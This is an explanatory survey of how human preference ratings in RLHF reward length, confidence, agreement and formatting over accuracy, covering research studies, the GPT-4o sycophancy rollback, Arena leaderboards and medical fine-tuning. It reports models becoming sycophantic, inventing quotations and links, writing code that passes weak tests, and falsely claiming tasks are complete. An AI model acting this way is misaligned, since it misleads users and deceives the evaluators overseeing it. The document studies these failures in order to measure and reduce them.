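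WebGPT's raters had only a mild preference for length, choosing the longer answer 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model learned little from most comparisons, and its most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favored the longer answer. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that longer answers won only half the time, its accuracy on new comparisons fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance, so it had evidently learned little else that was useful.

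A reward model trained on a balanced version of the Stack Exchange data was still 61.9% accurate. The language model trained with it wrote much shorter answers (148 tokens on average), which beat those from ordinary RLHF in 57% of comparisons. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) looks for the same kind of exaggeration in other features by comparing how strongly each one correlates with people's choices and with a reward model's scores.

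Singhal and colleagues did not check whether the extra text was true, so their results don't show whether the longer answers were more accurate.

### Confidence

Finding a false claim takes effort, so raters may rely on how sure an answer sounds. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied this with crowd workers who judged summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group rated 900 texts from 1 to 5 by whatever standards they thought important. Another group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers estimated that refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source material lowered them much less.

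In a second experiment, the researchers told models to write either authoritatively or cautiously and hid this instruction from the crowd workers. They also annotated 300 texts themselves for each kind of error, to estimate the true error rate. The crowd workers missed factual errors, especially in assertive texts. They marked more factual errors in the cautious texts than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer there, apparently because the cautious texts were shorter and made fewer claims.

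Assertiveness and rated quality had a correlation of 0.68. It isn't clear which causes the other, since a good answer may sound more assertive because it is good. Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta trained on a large amount of preference data, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. This is only weak evidence about RLHF because the models differed in many other ways.

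As an attention check, the crowd workers were shown some texts written for a different prompt. These texts were irrelevant to the request but should have been just as accurate. The workers still marked more factual errors in them, even though their instructions were to judge facts independently of the request. Their poor overall impression of the texts had apparently affected their judgement of the facts.

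### Agreement

Sycophancy could arise in a similar way if people are more likely to approve of answers that agree with them. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested this on 15,000 comparisons from an open set that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or assertive they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. A regression then predicted the rater's choice:

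$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{i=1}^{23} \alpha_i\,\phi_i\right)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ shows more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ does and 0 if both show it equally, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight of that feature. This simple model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features most predictive of raters' preferences, though not always the strongest. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal. However, GPT-4 supplied the truthfulness labels, so the weight on that feature is only as reliable as GPT-4's fact-checking.

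No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but reinforcement learning can magnify even an effect this small. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a difference of 0.24 in reward. With $\beta$ at 0.25, as in the earlier examples, the optimal model multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by 2.6. If $\beta$ is 0.05, it multiplies them by more than 120.

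As Sharma and colleagues optimised answers more strongly against the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They suggest this happened because the preference model also rewarded many other features, including truthfulness.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) narrows the claim further. It re-examines the Anthropic data and two other collections, taking into account whether the user's own claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. An analysis that counts all agreement alike can't distinguish raters who encourage flattery from those who reward agreement with a true statement.

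Human ratings may still put some pressure on models to be sycophantic, because raters can't mark down flattery they don't notice. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which participants trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### Familiar wording

Some preferences depend on features that raters would probably not mention if asked. Lambert lists prefix bias, in which the opening of an answer disproportionately influences the rater's choice. He considers wordiness and formatting habits easier to detect and reduce than sycophancy, which reflects human tendencies that developers may not think to cover in their guidelines.

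Another of these preferences is typicality bias. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people systematically prefer familiar text to novel alternatives, and this helps explain why models give less varied answers after RLHF or DPO. The solution to the RLHF objective shows how that could happen. Familiar text is roughly what a base model finds probable, so suppose that raters add a bonus of $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to an answer's reward $r$. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal model gives

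$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Without the bonus, two equally good answers with probabilities of 70% and 30% would keep those probabilities. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the exponent is 2 and they become about 84% and 16%. A smaller $\beta$ makes the effect stronger.

A rater who can't tell a popular myth from the truth may also prefer the myth because it is familiar. Typicality bias probably isn't the only cause of repetitive answers, though. Kirk and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reduced variety even when using the same reward model to select answers did not.

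The guide also describes recovering variety without retraining by asking the model for several answers, each with a probability, and then sampling from that list. To the extent that this works, training has made less familiar answers harder to get but has not removed the model's ability to write them.

### More approval without more accuracy

If raters reward signs of accuracy, a model can learn to produce those signs without becoming more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests for this on two tasks with known answers. One used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice, and an evaluator with access to the passage had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other used APPS, a set of programming problems. Evaluators had ten minutes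 to judge each program the model wrote, and could write tests and run it.

The language models had about 7 billion weights. For QuALITY, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare assistants, and the other on people's evaluations of arguments about passages like those in QuALITY. For programming, they had too few human evaluations to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had typically written two or three simple tests.

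Thirty-five people from Upwork judged the QuALITY answers and ten students judged the programs, without knowing whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but the evaluators' judgements did:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
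| QuALITY, task-specific evaluations | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false-positive rate, in the last column, rose by about 24 percentage points on QuALITY and 18 on programming. Wen and colleagues calculated it only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the rise. In the second row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Evaluators put no less effort into judging the model after its training, since they used all three minutes for both versions on QuALITY and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on those written before.

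The evaluators' explanations show what had changed. Both versions of the QuALITY model invented evidence, but the RLHF version's inventions were more convincing. In one answer about academic publishing, it supported the wrong choice with a made-up quotation full of economic statistics. Its arguments also contradicted themselves less often. These changes are partly stylistic, but inventing statistics also adds new false claims.

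After training, the model's incorrect programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators had to rely on running tests. The programs often passed all of these tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

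The models were small by current standards, and three minutes is very little time for a passage of that length. The task also supplied the facts, so the experiment did not test whether RLHF changes stored knowledge. It shows that human approval can rise a good deal without any real improvement in accuracy. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who check a model by reading a few of its answers could be fooled too.

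### Raters in a better position to judge

The answer keys in this experiment also depended on human judgement. For each QuALITY question, three to five people with no time limit determined the right answer, and people wrote an average of 34 tests for each programming problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for being correct by these keys, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled evaluators far less often. Reinforcement learning could therefore improve accuracy, and the problem with the ordinary training was its reward.

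Giving raters more time may not be enough by itself. The task-specific reward model in the second row of the table learned from evaluators with no time limit, yet the language model trained with it became just as misleading. Persuasive arguments may still have swayed those evaluators, or the reward model may have learned cues that correlated with correct answers in its training data. Checking answers against an answer key avoids both problems when a key exists.

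Expertise and specific criteria should also help. Hosking and colleagues caught errors that the crowd workers missed, though the researchers had more reason to look carefully and weren't impartial. But the crowd workers had a separate box for factual errors, and tone still influenced what they marked, so a specific criterion helps less when raters can't check it. The researchers expect that precise instructions, many examples and knowledgeable annotators would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, also recommends clear guidelines and asking raters to explain their rankings.

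A rubric turns such criteria into a score by listing specific points that an answer should or shouldn't contain and assigning marks to each. For the question about taking ibuprofen with lithium, an expert might award five marks for the warning about toxic levels and three for advising the user to ask a pharmacist about other painkillers, and deduct five for saying that ibuprofen is usually fine. The blunt and courteous versions of the warning would then score the same, and the friendly answer with the wrong advice would come last. During reinforcement learning, a model judge can apply the rubric to each new answer, so the expert doesn't have to read them all.

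A rubric can reward only what its author thought to include. The programming reward in Wen and colleagues' experiment resembled a two-item rubric, and the model learned to write programs that passed simple tests but were no more correct than before. A longer rubric should be harder to satisfy with a wrong answer, but it takes experts more work to write, and the model judge can still misapply it.

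A reward model sometimes contains information about truth that its ordinary scores don't fully reflect. Sharma and colleagues used the preference model behind Claude 2 to pick the best of several answers, first with its ordinary scores and then with the scores it gave after a conversation in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. The second method selected more truthful answers, although the preference model's weights were the same. Training a language model on the second kind of score would reward truth more directly without new facts from raters, but the experiment used the scores only to select among answers.

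Raters can also write down what is wrong with an answer. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes one way to use these comments. The model drafts several revisions in response to a comment, a scoring function picks the one that follows the comment best, and the model is fine-tuned on the chosen revisions. If a rater comments that an answer should have mentioned that ibuprofen can raise lithium levels, the revision could add that fact to the training data.

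The method depends on the model's ability to follow the comment. In a simple test of removing offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time, while a version with about 1.3 billion weights succeeded only 1.1% of the time. These models are old, and the test did not measure factual accuracy, so the result shows only why this method was once limited to large models.

### Auditing the data before training

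Developers could also check their preference data for patterns they don't want a model to learn before training on it. Singhal and colleagues measured length and Sharma and colleagues chose 23 features, but both had to decide in advance what to look for. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, instead used a model's internal features to find candidate patterns.

They obtained these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many features respond to something recognisable, such as a refusal or a discussion of scripture. The main version of the audit works like this:

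1. Run the model on both answers in every pair, record which features are active and group features that tend to occur together.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters by the features that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer won.
3. For each cluster, measure how much more often a group of features occurs in the chosen answers than in the rejected ones, and compare this with the rest of the data.

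The last step computes

$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i\in B_k}\left[u_{i,m}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{i\notin B_k}\left[u_{i,m}\right]$$

where $B_k$ is a cluster of pairs. For pair $i$, each feature in group $m$ counts as 1 if it is active only in the chosen answer, −1 if only in the rejected one and 0 otherwise, and $u_{i,m}$ is the average of these values. A large positive $\Delta_{k,m}$ means that the data favours those features in that cluster more than elsewhere. The subtraction is needed because chosen answers tend to be longer, which makes many features more common in them for no other reason. A second version of the audit starts from the prompts, to find lessons that apply only to certain kinds of request.

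Bhalla and colleagues tested the predictions by training a model. They applied the audit to Dolci, an open collection of post-training data from the OLMo project, trained Llama-3.1-8B on it with DPO and compared the features of the model's answers before and after. The main version of the audit predicted the changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9 (where 1 would be perfect). The version based on prompts reached 0.58, perhaps because many of its clusters covered only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci too, so the predictions might be less accurate for other requests.

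The audit found many changes in formatting and tone, but also some that went beyond style. Some pairs favoured answers that complied with unsafe requests, and after DPO the model refused fewer harmful requests than the SFT version. It learned from other pairs to go along with users' speculative ideas about physics, or to add links to answers on sensitive subjects. Almost all the links that Bhalla and colleagues inspected were invented. A rater might see links as a sign of a well-researched answer, although the data doesn't show why those answers won.

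Developers can then try to keep the model from learning a particular lesson. One method is to subtract a penalty from the reward,

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s_u(x,y)$$

where $s_u$ measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted feature $u$ and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Another is to leave the tokens that show the feature out of the training. Both worked well for bold text, emojis, tables, horizontal lines and dashes. They generally brought formatting back to about the level of the SFT model with little loss of accuracy on standard tests. So at least for this model and dataset, heavy formatting wasn't necessary for most of its accuracy. But the corrections were often imprecise, and a penalty on one kind of formatting tended to reduce the others too.

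Sycophancy was harder to correct. The best intervention for agreement about physics lowered it on average, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On broader tests of sycophancy, the model already scored high after SFT, and DPO changed the score only slightly. Increasing the penalty brought sycophancy back to roughly the SFT level but no lower, and large penalties reduced accuracy. Most of the sycophancy in this case arose before the preference training, so reducing it further would probably require changing the example answers as well.

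## What deployed assistants have shown

Users also judge a released assistant's answers, either by clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down or by voting between two models on a public website. Unlike hired raters, they are not told what to value. Developers use the clicks for training and the vote results in advertising. Both practices led to public embarrassments within three weeks in April 2025, the first for OpenAI and the second for Meta.

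### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. By Sunday the company realized that the model had become too eager to please. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

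In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback when updating the model. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. As well as flattering people, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

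An example with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary reward is 0.3 lower for a flattering answer than for a candid one, while a reward based on clicks is 0.6 higher. With $\beta$ at 0.25, as in the earlier examples, optimal training on the primary reward alone multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by 0.3. If the clicks receive 40% of the weight, the combined reward is 0.06 higher for the flattering answer, and training multiplies its odds by about 1.3. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

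The tests before release gave little warning. Offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally had good results. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test results therefore depended partly on the same kind of signal the model had just been trained on, which made the test poorly suited to detecting that the signal was misleading.

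No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, and some were more concerned about its changed tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI released it anyway because of positive results from users, and later said that decision was wrong.

The company can be sure of what it changed and what its tests showed, but it is much less sure of the cause. It describes its explanation as an early assessment, in which each change "may have played a part" and user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Training the same update without the new reward would be the obvious check, but the company doesn't mention doing so in either account. It is also unclear how new the use of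 clicks was, since the company describes them as an ordinary part of training in the first account and as an addition in this update in the second.

The episode probably had little to do with stored knowledge. OpenAI said the Sunday-night change to the system prompt mitigated much of the harm, and a prompt can't alter a model's weights. A model that validates a user's doubts may still endorse false claims, but OpenAI released no figures on factual accuracy before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how often this happened.

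Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a launch. Previously it had used its hallucination tests mainly to track progress. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good, and to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, OpenAI had proposed weighting users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Doing so might catch flattery that people tire of, but someone who never discovers that an answer was wrong may stay satisfied with it.

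### Turning votes into rankings

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, lets visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard ranked 427 models using 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, like the reward models described earlier, except that the score belongs to a language model and not to a single answer. If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the strengths of models $A$ and $B$, then

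$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(b_A - b_B)$$

A logistic regression finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The site then converts them to a scale like the one used for chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon was in first place by 7 points, so voters should prefer it to the runner-up about 51% of the time. Only 34 points separated first place from fifteenth, which means the first-place model should win 55% of the time. When scores are this close, a small advantage in style can move a model up many places.

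LMSYS, the group that ran the site in 2024, tried to measure that advantage. In *Does style matter?* (2024), it added the style of the two answers to the regression:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(b_A - b_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\right)$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on one feature, and $c_k$ measures how much voters favour that feature. The four features were length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For the length feature, LMSYS divided the difference in length by the total length, then normalised the result. A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

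Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B and always writes twice as much, and that this difference in length comes to 1 after normalising. LMSYS estimated the coefficient for length at 0.249. Leaving layout aside, the calculation is

$$\log\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405 = (b_A - b_B) + 0.249$$

so the difference in strength is only 0.156. A's lead falls from 70 points to 27, and the model predicts that A would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. If B's answers were twice as long as A's, A would win 48%. Votes between these two models could not have supplied the coefficient, because A always wrote more. The regression has to learn it from other votes, in which the same models' answers vary in length.

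Length had by far the largest coefficient. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. The one for lists rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the regression, presumably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. The table shows how some models' ranks changed once the regression included all four features. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
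|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini were level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ordinary leaderboard but well behind it after the adjustment. Layout mattered more for some models than its small coefficients suggest. Claude 3 Opus rose two places when LMSYS controlled only for length, but eight when it controlled only for layout.

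LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. If writing out the reasoning makes an answer both longer and better, the length coefficient may include some of the improvement in quality. A model could then lose points for useful content. In laboratory experiments, simulated raters can prefer a model that was rewarded only for length. This makes a real preference for length plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the coefficient comes from that preference.

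The adjusted score doesn't measure accuracy either. If the two answers about lithium and ibuprofen have the same length and layout, a vote for the friendly but wrong one still raises the score of the model that wrote it.

The first version left out tone, among other features. In 2025, Arena added the number of emojis and a rating of each model's tone by Gemini 2.0 Flash. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a model to insult them for fun. Controlling for layout, tone and emojis lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. This analysis has the same weakness as the first, since a cheerful answer might also be a better one.

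Voters' tastes seem fairly steady over time but not across tasks. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found little change in the style coefficients between April and July 2025. A month later, LMArena turned off style control by default on its search leaderboard because style had different effects there, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). In May 2026, it added terms for two further biases in votes from ongoing conversations. Voters favoured the model on the left, and a model did better when one from the same company had written the previous turns. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also controls for how long an answer takes to load.

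### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it announced that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1,417 on LMArena (quoted in Willison, 2025), where the leading models then scored a little over 1,400. But Meta released a different version for people to download.

LMArena responded in a statement, which Willison also reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules did not match what the site expected. It promised to tighten its policies, add the downloadable version and publish more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers. The Decoder (2025) reported that those answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

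Meta told The Verge that it experimented with all kinds of versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, which relays this reply, calls it somewhat evasive but notes in Meta's defence that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that the model's label included the word "Experimental". However, readers were not told that the score did not apply to the downloadable model.

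The downloadable version entered the leaderboard in 32nd place, according to a post on X quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. If the two versions shared a base model, as their names suggest, post-training alone made one far more popular. Outsiders can't tell which changes were responsible because Meta did not publish the experimental version's training data, and the votes don't show which version was more accurate.

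Meta also announced that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on a wide range of standard tests. But in November 2026, Arena's votes ranked the downloadable Maverick 260th, behind Gemini 2.0 Flash (217th) and the two dated versions of GPT-4o from 2024 (236th and 251st). Voters may have disliked Maverick's style, or its test scores may not have carried over to everyday requests.

A developer could also gain from style without training for it by testing many private versions and announcing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticises private testing and selective reporting of scores on LMArena. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the advantage is minimal because fresh votes soon remove any selection bias. It also said that a claimed boost of more than 100 points came from a simulation with an arbitrary amount of variation.

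LMArena's argument holds when a version leads by luck. If ten versions are equally good and each measured score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high, and new votes will correct it. But if one version uses a tone that voters like, it really is more popular, so new votes will confirm its lead. Since September 2025, the site has marked the score of a model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has collected enough votes after its release, but this also corrects only for luck.

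### Comparing one release with the next

OpenAI describes its safety tests for major launches in public documents called system cards. Comparing scores for sycophancy and factual accuracy across successive releases could show whether the two change together, but not why, because even a single ChatGPT update often combines many small adjustments, a new model may also have a different base model, and outsiders can't see the training data or intermediate versions.

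The choice of measure can also make the two scores move together. Suppose an older model answers 70% of questions correctly when asked plainly and 50% when the user suggests a wrong answer. A newer model scores 80% and 60%. The newer model looks less sycophantic if we measure its accuracy when the user suggests a wrong answer. But the suggestion lowers both models' accuracy by 20 points, so the two look equally sycophantic if we measure the drop. A better test would use only questions that both models answer correctly when asked plainly, then count how often each adopts the user's wrong answer. This would at least keep better recall from being mistaken for greater candour.

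Arena has begun to measure what models do as well as which answers people prefer. In June 2026, it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The leaderboard counts events such as retries and signs of user disapproval. In October, it added an index of failures, including false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task.

These measures have also needed correction. The agent leaderboard's "steerability" score at first counted only whether a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit and one that was right the first time earned none. In September 2026, Arena changed the formula to score every turn it can, including those that needed no correction.

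## Training experiments in medicine

Researchers who fine-tune models for medicine can test them on licensing exams, which have answer keys, and ask clinicians to judge whether their long answers are sound. By doing both, they can see whether training that raises clinicians' opinion of a model's answers also makes the model more accurate.

### Forty answers from clinicians

The best-known early example is Google's Med-PaLM. Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, built it from Flan-PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights that had already been through SFT on many general tasks. (This is not the Singhal who studied answer length.) Flan-PaLM scored 67.6% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, about 17 points above the previous best. Clinicians were much less impressed by its long answers to questions that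 patients might ask.

Five clinicians then wrote sample answers to such questions and dropped the questions they felt they could not answer well, which left 40 examples. The researchers trained a soft prompt, a sequence of 100 vectors that the model processes before the written prompt as if they were extra tokens. Each vector contains 18,432 numbers, according to the preprint, *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), so training adjusted about 1.84 million numbers and left the model's original 540 billion weights unchanged.

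Another panel of nine clinicians rated answers to 140 new questions without knowing their source:

| Clinicians' judgement | Flan-PaLM | Med-PaLM | Clinicians' own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with scientific consensus | 61.9% | 92.6% | 92.9% |
| Could lead to harm | 29.7% | 5.9% | 5.7% |
| Leaves out important information | 47.6% | 15.1% | 11.1% |
| Shows correct recall of medical knowledge | 76.3% | 95.4% | 97.8% |
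| Shows incorrect recall of medical knowledge | 23.1% | 16.9% | 3.6% |
| Contains incorrect or inappropriate content | 16.1% | 18.7% | 1.4% |

Forty answers to other questions can't have supplied the facts needed to answer these 140. Nearly all the medical knowledge in Med-PaLM's answers must already have been in Flan-PaLM, and the soft prompt mainly changed how much of it appeared in the answers.

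Some of the improvement probably came from longer answers. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the soft prompt taught the model to write much more detailed answers, which would omit less but leave more room for mistakes. Raters marked whether an answer contained any correct recall, and a longer answer is more likely to contain some. But it is also more likely to contain some incorrect recall, which became less common, so length can't explain all of the improvement.

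The rise from 16.1% to 18.7% in the last row is within the margin of error, but there was clearly no large improvement. About one Med-PaLM answer in ten contained a mistake that the rater considered clinically important. This is compatible with the figure for agreement with the consensus, because an answer can match the consensus on its main point and still get a detail wrong. Only one clinician rated each answer, so each rating also depends on which clinician gave it.

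Before any medical tuning, agreement among Flan-PaLM's sampled answers also gave some indication of which answers were doubtful, though a reader can't see this agreement in a single confident paragraph. Singhal and colleagues sampled 41 answers to each MedQA question and withheld the most common one when too few samples agreed with it. When they withheld answers to 45% of the questions, accuracy on the rest reached 82.5%.

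### What counted as a preference

Med-PaLM learned only from examples. In *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested whether DPO adds anything after SFT. They used Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, with fewer than 5,000 training examples per task. They call the starting models "base", but both had already been trained as assistants.

The exam task used MedQA questions about diagnosis and treatment with the answer options removed, so the models had to produce an answer themselves. At least two physicians graded each answer. Results for the classification and triage tasks are F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found (1 is perfect).

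| Task | Model | Start | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended exam questions | Llama 3 | 7% | 28% | 36% |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% |
| Recognising a urinary infection (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Should a doctor or an assistant reply? (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Is the patient's message urgent? (F1) | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
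| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Summary quality (1 to 5) | Llama 3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 |

(The abstract and the results section disagree about one of Mistral's scores.)

Savage and colleagues conclude that SFT is enough for simple classification, while DPO helps with more complex tasks. They hypothesize, but did not test, that SFT strengthens associations between words, whereas DPO allows deeper comprehension because it learns from bad answers as well as good ones. A simpler explanation for the urinary infection result is that the models scored 0.97 or 0.98 after SFT and had almost no room to improve. DPO also did not help Mistral judge urgency in the triage task, which the researchers call complex.

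In the preference data for the exam questions, the preferred answer was the correct one and the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random. For classification and triage, the preferred answer was a physician's label and the rejected one was a label the physician had not chosen. Nobody compared two answers and chose the better one, so the data was closer to an answer key than to a record of human preferences.

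SFT had already used the same correct answers, so the rejected answers were the only new material in DPO. On exam questions these could be informative, because examiners write wrong options that a student might choose. In triage they added nothing, because if a doctor should reply, an assistant shouldn't. Yet Llama's triage score rose from 0.58 to 0.74, so either DPO made better use of the labels or the models benefited from more training. The researchers chose the best of several SFT runs, which makes it less likely that more SFT would have had the same effect. But DPO took two to four times as much computing time, and they did not compare it with an equally long extra round of SFT.

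The exam scores are the most relevant to medical knowledge, and the gains from DPO were statistically significant for both models. But the scores don't show what the models learned. Llama started 15 points behind Mistral and finished only 4 behind, so part of its gain may have come from learning to commit to a single diagnosis in the form the graders expected. The 4,095 training questions also covered the same kind of material as the 410 test questions, so they probably taught the models some of the facts directly. The rest of the improvement could come from better access to facts the models had already stored.

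The summary results are even harder to interpret. GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, a small Llama 2 model wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 then graded the results. A model trained this way learns to write more like GPT-4, and GPT-4 may have given its summaries higher scores for that reason. DPO raised scores by only 0.10 to 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and no physician checked whether the summaries had become more accurate.

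### Physicians who corrected the drafts

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, trained the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 to turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a note for the medical record. Physicians in the study compared answers and also changed them.

In the last stage of training, the model wrote three drafts of each note, and three physicians shared the work of choosing the best and the worst. They judged the drafts on correctness, format and readiness for use. They also made small corrections to the best draft, some of them factual. The researchers then used DPO to train the model on the corrected draft and the worst one, and repeated the process once with new drafts.

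Choosing between two drafts of a medical note gives the model at most one bit of information, but a correction can contain a fact. For example, a patient might mention taking ibuprofen for a sore knee when every draft lists paracetamol. Ranking the drafts would not show the model the right drug, but a physician could supply it by changing one word. Because the correct drug is in the conversation, this correction mainly teaches the model to stick to what the patient said. In the note's section on diagnosis and treatment, a correction could also supply medical knowledge.

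The physicians said the most common problem in the first drafts was inaccurate or invented information. Two of the three said the notes had improved significantly after one round and contained less invented information. Wang and colleagues did not train a second model on the same choices without the corrections, so it is impossible to tell how much the corrections contributed.

Three other physicians then rated notes for 40 new conversations without knowing whether a physician, the trained model or Google's Gemini Pro had written them. In 90.4% of the evaluations, the trained model's notes were at least acceptable for accuracy, completeness and readiness. Gemini Pro's notes scored highest on all three. The trained model's notes scored slightly higher than the physicians' for readiness but slightly lower for accuracy. Wang and colleagues suggest that physicians may tolerate small factual errors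 in a note that needs less editing.

Style had less influence on these ratings than it does in many such comparisons. The researchers gave all the notes the same spacing and capitalisation, and told the physicians and both models to follow the same note format. The median lengths were also close (118 words for the physicians and 128 for each model). But because there were only three raters, the researchers chose not to test whether the differences in scores were statistically significant.

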